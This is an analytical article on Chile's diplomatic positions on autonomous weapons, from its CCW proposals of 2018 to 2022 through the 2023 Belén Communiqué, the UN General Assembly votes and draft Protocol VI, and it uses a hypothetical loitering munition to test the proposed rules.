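# Chile's endorsement of the 2023 Belén Communiqué on autonomous weapons

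## Chile's treaty proposals before 2023

In February 2023, Chile and the other states of Latin America and the Caribbean adopted the Belén Communiqué in Costa Rica, calling for the urgent negotiation of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The communiqué creates no legal duty, so the value of Chile's endorsement depends on what Chile does in the forums where states could start that negotiation. Chile had been making proposals in one of those forums since 2018.

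### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensors and software to select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. A drone whose pilot picks the target on a screen falls outside the definition, even if it flies automatically. Close-in defensive systems, which engage incoming targets by themselves within set parameters, are a harder case, and delegates have discussed whether the talks should cover them. Much of the debate is about meaningful human control, the standard that people must keep real control over the use of force, and governments define that standard differently.

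Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. In 1995 its parties pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. They first met informally on autonomous weapons in May 2014, and since 2017 they have discussed them in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to every party despite its name. Diplomats in Geneva call the subject lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS.

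The group works by consensus, and its 2018 mandate required it to conduct its work and adopt its report that way (Group of Governmental Experts 2018). A single objecting nation can therefore block a mandate, as the Carnegie Council noted in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The group cannot open treaty negotiations by itself. It can only recommend a mandate to the High Contracting Parties, the states that have joined the CCW, which also decide by consensus, at an annual meeting or a periodic review conference. A single state opposed to a treaty can therefore block it at either stage.

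Under Article 8 of the convention, as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) has pointed out, any state or group of states can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all parties for their views, and if a majority agree (65 or more on current membership), a negotiating conference follows. Chile and its partners instead took the proposals described below to the expert group.

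They wanted a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates obligations for the states that join it. A political declaration only records what governments intend to do. Acheson, a treaty advocate who reported on the talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, granted in *New law needed now* (2018) that declarations can help, citing one that some 80 governments had joined to protect schools in wartime. But agreements on specific weapons, from biological arms to landmines, have been treaties. France, Germany and other mostly European states preferred a declaration in 2018, arguing that nobody had yet settled what an autonomous weapon or human control was.

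### The 2018 proposal and its fate

Austria, Brazil and Chile submitted their proposal to the group's August 2018 session. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists it as CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.7, while the group's own report lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.14. In a single operative sentence, the three countries proposed that the parties set up an open-ended expert group to negotiate a binding instrument to keep the "critical functions" of these weapons under meaningful human control. In the talks, critical functions include selecting a target and engaging it.

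That sentence contains no ban or definition. The three governments asked for permission to negotiate and left nearly all of the content to the negotiators. They had a model in a 2006 request by Austria, Mexico and four other governments, which asked the CCW for a mandate on cluster munitions in almost the same words. Human Rights Watch recorded that Chile formally supported that request. States banned cluster munitions in 2008, in a separate treaty outside the CCW.

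The 2018 request failed quickly. According to Acheson, the vast majority of countries wanted to negotiate, but the United States and Russia said they would reject a negotiating mandate and also opposed a political declaration. Germany offered a milder amendment, under which the group would explore options for an outcome document. The Group of Governmental Experts adopted neither proposal. It recommended ten more days of talks in 2019 on the existing terms, and the Austrian, Brazilian and Chilean wording appears in the chair's summary of the discussion, which is annexed to the group's report. The session also produced ten "possible guiding principles", including one that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the annual meeting of the parties in November cut the ten days to seven at Russia's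 insistence.

### The 2021 paper with Brazil and Mexico

Chile held the same position when the group met in September 2020. Speaking for itself, it stressed the advantages of a binding instrument over a declaration or a set of best practices, according to meeting notes that Human Rights Watch used in *Areas of Alignment* (2021). In June 2021 it submitted a new joint paper with Brazil and Mexico, whose title begins "Elements for a Future Normative Framework Conducive to a Legally Binding Instrument" and goes on to list the ethical, humanitarian and legal concerns at stake. The phrase "conducive to" is softer than the 2018 demand, and it fitted the group's task that year, which was to recommend a "normative and operational framework" to the CCW's review conference in December.

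The three countries generally spoke as a bloc in the 2021 sessions. Chile delivered their joint statement on 29 September, according to notes in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's version of *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023). They wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that made life-and-death decisions, lacked human control, left nobody to hold responsible, or were too complex for a person to understand, according to Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021). A large part of their case for new law was that existing law has no concept of meaningful human control.

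Chile joined a second, broader paper that year, with Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. The seven states distinguished whether a weapon can be used lawfully from whether anyone should use it at all, two questions that diplomats tend to treat as one. Chile made a similar point in the August session, when it warned of a future in which a human being is merely a spectator of violence carried out in their name, as Acheson (2021) reported in *Convergence against killer robots*.

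The December review conference gave the group no mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022) described this as a failure to agree on work towards any form of regulation, which is a little too strong. Anand and Puscas (2023) reproduced the decision in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute. Under the decision, the group was to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking existing CCW protocols into account as examples. This allowed a state to table a draft treaty but not to make anyone negotiate it.

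### The Chile and Mexico draft of August 2022

Chile and Mexico tabled *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.5), dated 8 August 2022, this time without Brazil. It builds on the 2021 paper and is the most detailed statement of what Chile wanted before the Costa Rica conference. Most competing proposals were less demanding. France and Germany had proposed a framework of measures for states to apply nationally, and a group including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan had offered non-binding principles and good practices.

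Chile and Mexico gave four reasons for a binding instrument. The main one concerned international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions. The two governments argued that states wrote these rules when humans made the value judgements in using force, and that the law still applies to autonomous weapons but is "insufficient". Their second reason was that the law deals mainly with use, while autonomous weapons need rules covering their whole life cycle. The third was that purely national measures would leave a patchwork of rules with no international benchmark. The fourth, an argument about where to negotiate, was that the CCW's own purpose includes continuing to codify and develop the law on weapons.

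Elsewhere in the paper they held that humanitarian law already implicitly requires meaningful human control. This is compatible with calling existing law "insufficient", because a government can deny an implicit requirement much more easily than one in a treaty it has joined. India, Russia and the United States held that existing law was enough. Some experts went further, including Christopher Korpela of the US Military Academy, who told the group in 2018 that if autonomy improved compliance with the law, using it would be more ethical than not using it. That is a serious objection to a total ban, but a weaker one to this draft, under which most autonomous weapons could remain lawful.

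The draft would prohibit the development and use of weapons with autonomous functions in these cases:

- humans cannot control them;
- nobody can use them in compliance with humanitarian law, for instance because they cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, cause unnecessary suffering, or have effects that cannot be limited as the law requires;
- their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

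Everything else would fall under rules on human control. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. The list is narrower than the one the three countries had argued for in 2021. It has no separate ban on machines making life-and-death decisions, and responsibility has moved from the prohibitions to a duty on states to investigate and punish. Neither government explained the change in the paper. The two governments quoted a 2013 UN report that defined autonomous weapons much as above, but wrote the draft's rules for "weapons which incorporate autonomous functionalities", a wider and undefined class.

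### A loitering munition under the draft

To make the rules easier to judge, suppose an artillery unit launches a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead, over a 10 km by 10 km square of farmland. It circles for up to forty minutes, then disarms itself. Its software has been trained on images to recognise armoured vehicles, and it dives on the first one it identifies. The operator has a video link and an abort button. In trials, the munition identified vehicles correctly 97% of the time.

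The draft's ban on weapons that humans cannot control does not cover this weapon while its communications link works. Without a link, it is unclear whether the ban applies, because the draft does not define control, and choosing the area and duration of the weapon's operation is a form of control.

Armed forces can also use the weapon lawfully. Against a tank column in open country, it can strike a military objective, its warhead causes wounds no crueler than a shell's, and the blast stays local. Launching it over a town full of buses might well be illegal, but the fault would lie in the decision to launch it there.

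The munition is most likely to fail the requirement that people can sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. Its engineers know the error rate but may be unable to say why the software mistook a tractor for a tank. Chile and Mexico set no threshold, so it is unclear whether 97 per cent accuracy is sufficient. A version that kept learning in flight would probably fail.

If it survives the bans, the munition comes under the duties that the draft places on its operator.

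| The operator must | Result for the munition |
|---|---|
| Be certain that adequate limits are in place, including limits of space and time | The box and the forty minutes probably suffice over farmland. Near a busy road they might not. |
| Be fully aware of the operational context and approve decisions about it | The operator needs a current picture of the whole box. One who sees only the munition's narrow camera view could miss a convoy of evacuees. |
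| Be certain of reliability and predictability in identifying, selecting and engaging targets | Three errors in a hundred is not certainty. Read literally, the munition fails. |
| Take precautions so that the weapon cannot change mission parameters without human validation | It passes if the software cannot widen the box, extend the time or add trucks to the target list. |
| Supervise constantly, and be able to interrupt and deactivate the weapon | It passes until jamming cuts the link. |
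| Verify that automatic deactivation works as intended | The unit must check the disarming function, especially if its legal assessment relies on it. |

Chile and Mexico's supervision duty would apply to weapons already in service. In 2018 delegates to the Group of Governmental Experts heard about an anti-tank artillery round whose submunitions scan an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, strike a target if they detect one, and otherwise self-destruct. An operator could not meet the duty with this round because nobody can abort the attack after release. The round had been operational for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. The presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than ordinary explosive shells.

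In a legal review, a state examines whether a new weapon would be lawful. Under the draft, reviewers would assess the weapon's reliability and predictability, ask whether its effects can be confined to military objectives and controlled in time and space, and confirm its intended use and the limits on its tasks and targets. They should refuse authorisation if there might be "less than full certainty" on any of these points. The loitering munition would fail this test on its trial figures. A weapon could therefore fall outside all the prohibitions, which require only "sufficient" predictability, and still be refused authorisation. The test's practical effect is uncertain because Chile and Mexico wrote that reviews "should" take this precautionary approach, but used "shall" for the prohibitions and the operator's duties.

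Under the draft, the state should have the means to investigate, prosecute and punish violations so that individuals answer for them, and commanders and operators are responsible for making sure they can meet their legal obligations. The draft doesn't mention programmers or manufacturers. The two governments insisted that any further rules should avoid an accountability gap, but their own rules leave one if, for example, the munition hits a tractor and kills the driver because of a flaw in the training images. A prosecutor might then find that the officer who chose the area and the operator at the screen had both acted reasonably.

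### The General Assembly statement of October 2022

Chile joined the 70-state joint statement that the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt delivered on 21 October 2022 in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and decides by vote. Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022) lists Chile among the signatories, along with its earlier partners Austria and Mexico, but does not list Brazil.

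The statement is much weaker than anything Chile had drafted. The signatories referred to "internationally agreed rules and limits" and to measures such as principles and good practices, but did not ask for a treaty. They could hardly have asked for one with the United States and the United Kingdom among them, and Stop Killer Robots acknowledged that some of the 70 disagreed about what form the international response should take. The signatories noted growing convergence on banning systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating the others, and they welcomed the conference Costa Rica was about to host. Chile's signature shows that it would support a modest common text, but is poor evidence of how much Chile itself wanted.

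In working papers submitted before its delegation went to Costa Rica, Chile publicly committed itself to a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations, with meaningful human control as its central standard, and asked for it to be negotiated in the CCW. These political commitments did not oblige Chile to vote or negotiate in a particular way. Chile and Mexico's 2022 draft contains no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, although ten other states, including Argentina and Costa Rica, were seeking one. It also does not specify what the two countries would do if states in Geneva continued to fail to reach consensus. Chile did not sponsor the draft Protocol VI that eight states put forward in July 2022.

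## The February 2023 conference and what the communiqué says

The states of Latin America and the Caribbean adopted the communiqué in Costa Rica without needing the consent of the United States or Russia, which attended only as observers. In Geneva, by contrast, a single objecting government could stop Chile's treaty proposals.

### A regional meeting outside the CCW

Costa Rica's government convened the conference on 23 and 24 February 2023 with the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a local non-governmental organisation. The communiqué is named after La Ribera de Belén, near San José, where the delegates met. The conference was the first of its kind in the region, according to Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

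Nearly every government in the region sent representatives, according to *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a Just Security article by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who both advocate a treaty. They counted thirteen observer states: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States.

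Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told delegates by video that nine years of attempts had produced no regulatory framework (The Tico Times, *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation*, 2023). Spoljaric Egger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warned that unconstrained use of autonomous weapons risked a loss of control over the use of force (*ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, 2023). Costa Rica's vice minister, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, had already told campaigners that "we cannot wait any longer" (Human Rights Watch, *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots*, 2023).

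Expectations in Geneva were low. Varella's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 1* (2023) records that, at an online consultation of the expert group on 20 February, Uruguay hoped the group would adopt more than a procedural report that year. The regional meeting let governments agree on a goal that the group could not adopt by consensus. It also included states outside the CCW, which could neither support nor block a CCW mandate but could help set the region's position at Belén. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), a comment by Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons law, singled out the Caribbean states among them. Members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted their own declaration that September. It covers matters such as border security and the diversion of weapons to criminals, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at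 CARICOM Conference*.

Docherty and Wareham wanted to go further and negotiate outside the CCW. States had made the landmine and cluster munition treaties that way, and the two argued that like-minded governments could agree a strong treaty in fifteen months or less. But the main military powers could stay out of such a treaty. Experts told the news agency AFP at the time of the conference that the United States and Russia were the main developers of autonomous weapons.

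### The communiqué's clauses

The communiqué has a preamble on risks and law, followed by a short list of actions. In the preamble, the states warned that new technologies pose "concrete challenges to international peace and security" and raise questions about people's role in war. They also said that assessing the ethical, legal, humanitarian and security implications requires a "holistic understanding" of how autonomy affects weapons and human control over them, according to The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons*.

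The states called it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control". They said human control prevents the further dehumanisation of warfare and ensures "individual accountability and state responsibility". Individual and state responsibility are separate. A court can convict a commander for an unlawful attack, and the state may owe reparations for it even if no individual is guilty. The states did not define meaningful human control or explain how much of it a weapon's operator needs.

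The Belén Communiqué draws on international humanitarian law, international human rights law and the UN Charter. Human rights law also applies outside armed conflict, for instance if police or border guards use autonomous weapons. The Charter governs when a state may resort to force.

The states also invoked the Martens Clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference. Under the clause, people remain protected by customary law, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience when no treaty rule covers a case. A government therefore cannot argue that a new weapon is lawful merely because no treaty mentions it. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can by itself make a weapon illegal or only helps in interpreting other rules. Besides invoking the clause, the states at Belén said that the international community should respond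 by "developing and strengthening the international legal framework".

In the rest of the preamble, the states recalled earlier diplomacy, noting the region's active part in the CCW expert group, the draft Protocol VI, and "elements for a future regulatory framework" that a group of states had presented. That phrase is close to the title of the 2021 paper by Brazil, Chile and Mexico, but The Costa Rica News doesn't name any countries in its account of the clause. The states also mentioned the 70-state statement of October 2022 and the region's declaration that it is a Zone of Peace.

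The Costa Rica News listed four actions on which the states agreed:

- to collaborate in promoting the "urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument", with prohibitions and regulations on autonomy in weapons systems;
- to participate actively in advancing common positions that would move those negotiations forward;
- to strengthen cooperation with international organisations, civil society, academia and others with relevant experience;
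- to continue discussions within the region, with a view to possible recommendations that states could promote in the CCW and other multilateral forums.

The first action's stated purpose is to ensure compliance with international law and "ethical perspectives", and to prevent the social and humanitarian impact of autonomy in weapons. Including ethics leaves room to ban weapons that people find unacceptable even if they could comply with humanitarian law.

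Accounts differ on how firmly the states bound themselves to the first action. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons represent urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023) both said that the states acknowledged the need to promote negotiations. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Stop Killer Robots Global Meeting Showcases Campaign's Strength* used the stronger word "committing". On either reading, the undertaking is to promote negotiations, which a state could do even if none began.

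### What the text leaves open

The communiqué does not specify where states should negotiate. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) welcomed a "decision to work in alternative forums", but this overstates what the governments agreed, which was to keep the CCW as one possible route and add "other multilateral fora". Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed action in various venues, notably the UN General Assembly or the Human Rights Council, according to Docherty and Wareham. The states used the word "urgent" but set no date for starting or finishing talks, and Article 36 acknowledged that the text has no specific roadmap.

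The communiqué also leaves the content of the treaty open. Stop Killer Robots, the ICRC and many governments wanted to prohibit weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people. The communiqué calls for "prohibitions and regulations" but doesn't list any. It therefore doesn't specify how a treaty should treat the loitering munition described earlier, which searches a square of farmland for armoured vehicles. A government could endorse the communiqué and later argue for banning that weapon, limiting where an army may launch it, or leaving it unrestricted because its operator has an abort button.

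This vagueness probably made it easier for more than thirty governments to agree, but it limits what anyone can later hold Chile to. Chile would clearly contradict the text if it opposed negotiating a treaty or wanted one without any prohibitions, but not if it preferred the CCW to the General Assembly or declined to support a ban on weapons that target people.

Even a clear contradiction would break no law. States bind themselves to a treaty by formally consenting to it, usually through signature and ratification. The communiqué is a political statement of a conference, and a government that endorses it takes on no legal duty to vote for a mandate, attend negotiations or join a treaty. It has political force because other governments and campaigners can cite it. Ten days after the conference, Sri Lanka cited it at the expert group in Geneva, alongside the 70-state statement, as a sign of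 growing momentum (Sri Lanka's Permanent Mission to the UN in Geneva, 2023).

### How it compares with the Chile and Mexico draft

Chile and Mexico had submitted their detailed draft in Geneva six months before the Belén conference. The communiqué has the same broad structure as that draft but almost none of its detail.

| Point | Chile and Mexico, August 2022 | Belén Communiqué, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
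| Form | Legally binding instrument | Legally binding instrument, with "urgent" negotiation |
| Subject | "Weapons which incorporate autonomous functionalities" | "Autonomy in weapons systems" |
| Prohibitions | Weapons that humans cannot control, that nobody can use lawfully, or whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand | Promised but not listed |
| Regulations | Limits on area and duration, constant supervision, strict legal reviews and other duties | Promised but not listed |
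| Existing law | "Insufficient" | In need of development and strengthening |
| Responsibility | States investigate and punish violations | Individual accountability and state responsibility, with no procedure |
| Forum | The CCW | The CCW and other multilateral forums |

Both texts cover autonomy as a feature of weapons, not just a closed class of fully autonomous machines. The similarities do not show that Chile helped write the communiqué, because by early 2023 many governments were using the same vocabulary, including those behind the 70-state statement. The largest change for Chile was in the choice of forum. In 2022 it had argued that the CCW was a suitable place to negotiate, and at Belén it joined a text under which the region could also promote recommendations elsewhere.

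### Chile's part in the conference

Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023), a campaign press release on a New Zealand news site, lists Chile as one of 29 participating states from the region. Little else is known about what Chile did there, and no statement by its delegation at the conference, or by its foreign ministry about it, has turned up. Peru's foreign ministry, by contrast, named its delegates and announced its support for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument, according to Andina's *Peru participates in conference on social, humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons* (2023).

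Chile may still have spoken at the conference, since delegations often make unpublished statements. But there is no basis for crediting it with a proposal, a drafting role or a preference about the forum. Chile's foreign ministry supported a binding instrument in the paragraphs on autonomous weapons in its *Implementación nacional del derecho internacional humanitario* (2026), but did not mention Belén there.

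Counts of the endorsers vary. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International wrote of more than 30. *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* gave 32, but the ICRC's president gave 33 in remarks reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*. Article 36, The Tico Times and the press release on Scoop also gave 33. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit whose president attended, wrote that 33 states "convened", which uses the number of endorsers as the number of participants.

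Latin America and the Caribbean has 33 states, all of which belong to OPANAL, the agency that oversees the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone. OPANAL's *Comunicado de los Estados Miembros* (2023), issued nine days before the conference, gives its membership as 33. Four of these states are missing from the list of participants on Scoop: Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Every published count of endorsements is higher than the 29 participants listed, so either some governments endorsed the text without attending or the list is incomplete.

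The discrepancy in the number of endorsers hardly affects Chile. If the total was 33, every state in the region endorsed the communiqué. If it was 32 or 31, one or two states did not, but these are more likely to be states missing from the list of participants than states that sent a delegation. The Harvard clinic also wrote that the participating states adopted the communiqué, and Chile participated. This is good evidence that Chile endorsed it, although none of these accounts lists the endorsers by name.

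### The American declaration and The Hague call

Governments had put forward two other texts on 16 February, a week before the conference. The United States proposed a political declaration on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence and autonomy. The State Department described it as "non-legally binding guidelines" on best practices, and at first did not say which countries might endorse it or when it would be final. The Netherlands issued a call to action at the end of a conference it had hosted with South Korea in The Hague. The Dutch government listed 57 countries as supporters.

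The Hague call and the American proposal both cover military AI in general, including uses unrelated to selecting targets. In The Hague call, governments warned that adopting AI too slowly could bring "a military disadvantage", and that adopting it without enough testing could cause inadvertent harm. Neither text contains a call for new international law. Docherty and Wareham objected that both allow the continued development of autonomous weapons as long as it complies with existing law, processes and ethical principles. Varella noted that the American proposal omits a basic part of the Belén text, the recognition that states should prohibit some of these weapons.

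Voluntary guidelines are useful because a government can apply them to its own forces immediately, and states that reject a treaty may accept them. But Docherty and Wareham worried that such states would use the guidelines to look active while avoiding binding rules.

It is unconfirmed whether Chile joined either text, in February 2023 or later. Accounts that put the number of countries behind The Hague call at 57 do not name them. In a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, Chile supported measures to keep irresponsible actors from acquiring and misusing harmful systems, but agreement on that point is not evidence that it endorsed either text. A state can follow voluntary guidelines while working for a treaty, so joining either text would conflict with the Belén Communiqué only if Chile treated the guidelines as a substitute for a treaty.

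### The Ibero-American communiqué of March 2023

On 25 March 2023, a month after the Belén conference, the heads of state and government of the Ibero-American countries issued a special communiqué on autonomous weapons at their summit in Santo Domingo. The group consists of Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries in Latin America and Europe, including Chile. The text, published by the group's secretariat (SEGIB) as *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), cites the Belén conference and repeats its four actions almost word for word.

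The leaders called for negotiating a binding instrument but dropped the word "urgent". They added human rights law to the treaty's stated purpose, where the states at Belén had named only humanitarian law as an example. In the clause on human control, they extended responsibility to non-state armed groups and mentioned the human rights of victims. They did not explain these changes, and they were no more specific about the forum, the deadline or the content of the prohibitions.

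This was Chile's second endorsement of a binding instrument as part of a group, this time at the level of heads of state and government. The communiqué contains no separate Chilean position, but it widened support for a treaty beyond the region because the Ibero-American group includes Andorra, Portugal and Spain, none of which had been an observer at Belén.

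## Chile's positions in 2023 and 2024

By the end of March 2023, Chile had joined large groups of governments in endorsing two communiqués that called for a binding treaty. It then took positions under its own name, first in recorded votes at the UN General Assembly and later in a written submission to the UN Secretary-General. It also joined the group of states behind a draft treaty.

### The General Assembly resolutions

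Austria introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2023. In resolution 78/241, the Assembly stressed the "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise, "in particular through" the expert group in Geneva. It asked the Secretary-General to seek views from governments, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry on these concerns and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report back the following year. The Assembly also gave the subject its own item on the 2024 agenda, which ensured that it would return to New York regardless of the outcome in Geneva.

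The First Committee approved the draft on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and Chile voted in favour, according to the meeting record of the UN General Assembly (2023). Chile voted in favour again on 22 December, when the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The Assembly's voting record shows that Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against.

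These votes are weak evidence of support for a treaty, because the resolution does not call for one. The United States also voted in favour, but told the committee that the time was not right to start negotiating a binding instrument.

The committee also voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the draft, and Chile voted to keep all of them. In one of them, states acknowledged the contribution of recent conferences, including the one in Costa Rica. Cuba and Nicaragua abstained on that paragraph, but it also covered the summit in The Hague, so they were not necessarily objecting to the mention of Belén.

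Chile did not co-sponsor the resolution. The First Committee's report, *General and complete disarmament* (UN General Assembly, 2023), lists 43 sponsors. Eleven are from Latin America and the Caribbean, including Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala and Mexico, Chile's former drafting partner. Most countries in the region, including Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Peru, also did not co-sponsor it.

A preference for negotiating in the CCW would not by itself explain why Chile did not sponsor Austria's text. The Netherlands wanted the CCW's expert group to work towards a binding instrument and still sponsored the text, as its delegate told the committee on 23 October (UN General Assembly, 2023). Chile's yes vote was consistent with the communiqué, but sponsoring the text would have been an easy way to do more towards its promise at Belén to participate actively in advancing common positions.

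The Assembly adopted a second resolution, 79/62, on 2 December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. It provided for informal consultations in New York in 2025, an option the Secretary-General had raised in his report that summer. Chile's vote and any sponsorship of the resolution are unconfirmed.

### Draft Protocol VI

A group of CCW parties had already drafted a complete treaty and proposed it as the convention's sixth protocol. By the group's count, 13 delegations submitted the draft to the expert group in July 2022, although some lists of the original sponsors include only eight. Eight of the 13 were Latin American: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Uruguay. The others were Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and the State of Palestine.

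The group revised the draft in May 2023. The new version described meaningful human control more concretely, reworded the ban on weapons that fall short of it, and moved the regulations into a separate section. For that section, the group borrowed from draft articles that the United States and six allies had submitted in March. The United States saw those articles as a way to clarify existing law before anyone negotiated a treaty, so the group may have borrowed from them to win over sceptics.

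Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic later added their support, which brought the group to 16. In May 2024, Chile and 13 other members of the group made a joint submission, which the United Nations (2024) reproduced in the Secretary-General's report, A/79/88. Argentina and Uruguay did not join it. Argentina sent a separate reply in which it wanted regulation to include political declarations and codes of conduct as well as binding instruments.

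According to the joint submission, the draft has a preamble and eight articles:

1. general provisions;
2. characterisation of the main terms;
3. prohibitions;
4. regulations;
5. review of weapons;
6. risk mitigation;
7. compliance;
8. consultations among the parties.

The central prohibition would bar states from designing, developing, producing, possessing, acquiring, deploying, transferring or using autonomous weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control. These include weapons whose operation nobody can predict, explain, anticipate, understand or trace. (The English text of the submission has a stray double negative here, but the intention is clear.)

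All other autonomous weapons would come under the regulations. People would have to be able to oversee a weapon, intervene in its operation and deactivate it. They would also have to be able to limit its types of target, where and for how long it is used, and the scale of force. States would test the weapons rigorously and limit the complexity of their data processing so that people can still understand and predict what the weapons do. States would also set up procedures that inform operators and enable them to exercise control. The parties could review and amend the protocol as technology changed.

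The 14 states said that meaningful human control requires a person to be able to make "moral and legal judgments about the acceptability of the effects of an attack", and a human user to be legally and morally responsible for those effects. This is clearer than a bare demand for control, but the joint submission does not settle what counts as the attack when a weapon searches for targets. When an operator sends a loitering munition over farmland for forty minutes, the attack could be the launch or the dive onto a particular vehicle. The operator can judge the launch in advance from what is known about the area, but has to be watching to judge the dive.

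### What Protocol VI adds to Chile's own draft

Chile and Mexico's 2022 draft had already combined prohibitions with regulations, but it would have prohibited only developing and using the banned weapons. An army could still have bought one abroad and kept it. Protocol VI would also prohibit buying and keeping them, which matters most for countries that import their arms.

Protocol VI also defines human control, which the 2022 draft relied on but left undefined. The limit on complex data processing appears to be new as well, and could be hard to meet. The joint submission does not specify how much complexity is too much, so negotiators would have to decide whether image-recognition software like the loitering munition's meets the limit.

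On testing, the joint submission refers only to rigorous testing, which is less than the full certainty that Chile and Mexico wanted in 2022. Like the 2022 draft, it does not list a separate ban on weapons that target people.

The group called its text a "suggested blueprint" for starting negotiations, so Chile's support does not commit it to every clause. But supporting the draft was Chile's clearest step in these two years towards what it had endorsed at Belén. In the joint submission, Chile and the others called for negotiations on a binding treaty "as soon as possible". They also wanted the process to draw on human rights law, the UN Charter, criminal law and environmental rules, among other fields.

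Chile's name is also on another group text in the same UN report, the Ibero-American communiqué of March 2023, which 22 governments resubmitted on 24 May 2024. The UN's English translation calls for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument, but the version published by the Ibero-American secretariat lacks the word "urgent".

### Chile's national submission of 2024

Chile also replied to the Secretary-General on its own, in Spanish. The reply is not printed with the other national submissions in A/79/88, probably because it arrived after the cut-off of 25 May 2024. The UN posted later replies on its website in their original language. Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, summarised Chile's reply in English in its *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). It cautioned that its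 short summaries may contain translation errors. The summary is a good guide to Chile's main positions, but not to its exact wording.

According to Automated Decision Research's summary, Chile supported a binding instrument and considered the CCW the most appropriate framework for one, in the form of an additional protocol. Chile named unpredictability as one of the main challenges of autonomy in weapons, and wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and systems whose "decisions" nobody can explain. It also recommended avoiding using autonomous weapons in urban or densely populated areas, to reduce the risk of striking civilians by mistake or causing disproportionate harm.

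The proposed prohibition resembles the 2022 draft's ban on weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, but the campaign's summary omits that qualifier. If Chile dropped it, the ban would be much wider, because every weapon is unpredictable to some degree. The loitering munition's average performance is predictable, for instance, but nobody can predict which vehicles it will misidentify. A paraphrase is not enough to show that Chile intended the change.

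The 2022 draft allowed an operator to use an autonomous weapon in a town if the weapon stayed within the required limits and the attack was lawful. Chile now advised against using such weapons in populated areas in general, which is simpler to apply than assessing each attack. But defenders of a city under drone attack may want automatic guns or interceptors close to the people they are protecting, and Chile's advice, read literally, would discourage this. Some governments told the Secretary-General that certain automatic air-defence systems should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. The summary does not record whether Chile made an exception for them.

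Automated Decision Research found requests for a ban on weapons that target people in 12 of the 58 submissions from states and groups of states. Its summary of Chile's submission mentions neither such a request nor meaningful human control. The omission of meaningful human control is probably not significant, since in May Chile had joined a submission centered on that standard.

### The Vienna conference

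Austria held a conference on autonomous weapons, "Humanity at the Crossroads", in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. In his summary, the Austrian chair affirmed a "strong commitment to work with urgency" for an international legal instrument. He called the targeting of people a most pressing ethical issue and warned that software that singles out particular groups of people would be prone to bias from its training data.

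Automated Decision Research reported that 32 states had endorsed the summary by August 2024, but did not name them. Whether Chile was among them is unconfirmed. If it was, it endorsed urgency for a third time in a text that specified no forum, and went slightly further than its own proposals on the targeting of people. Endorsing the summary would not have committed Chile to a ban.

### Geneva or another forum

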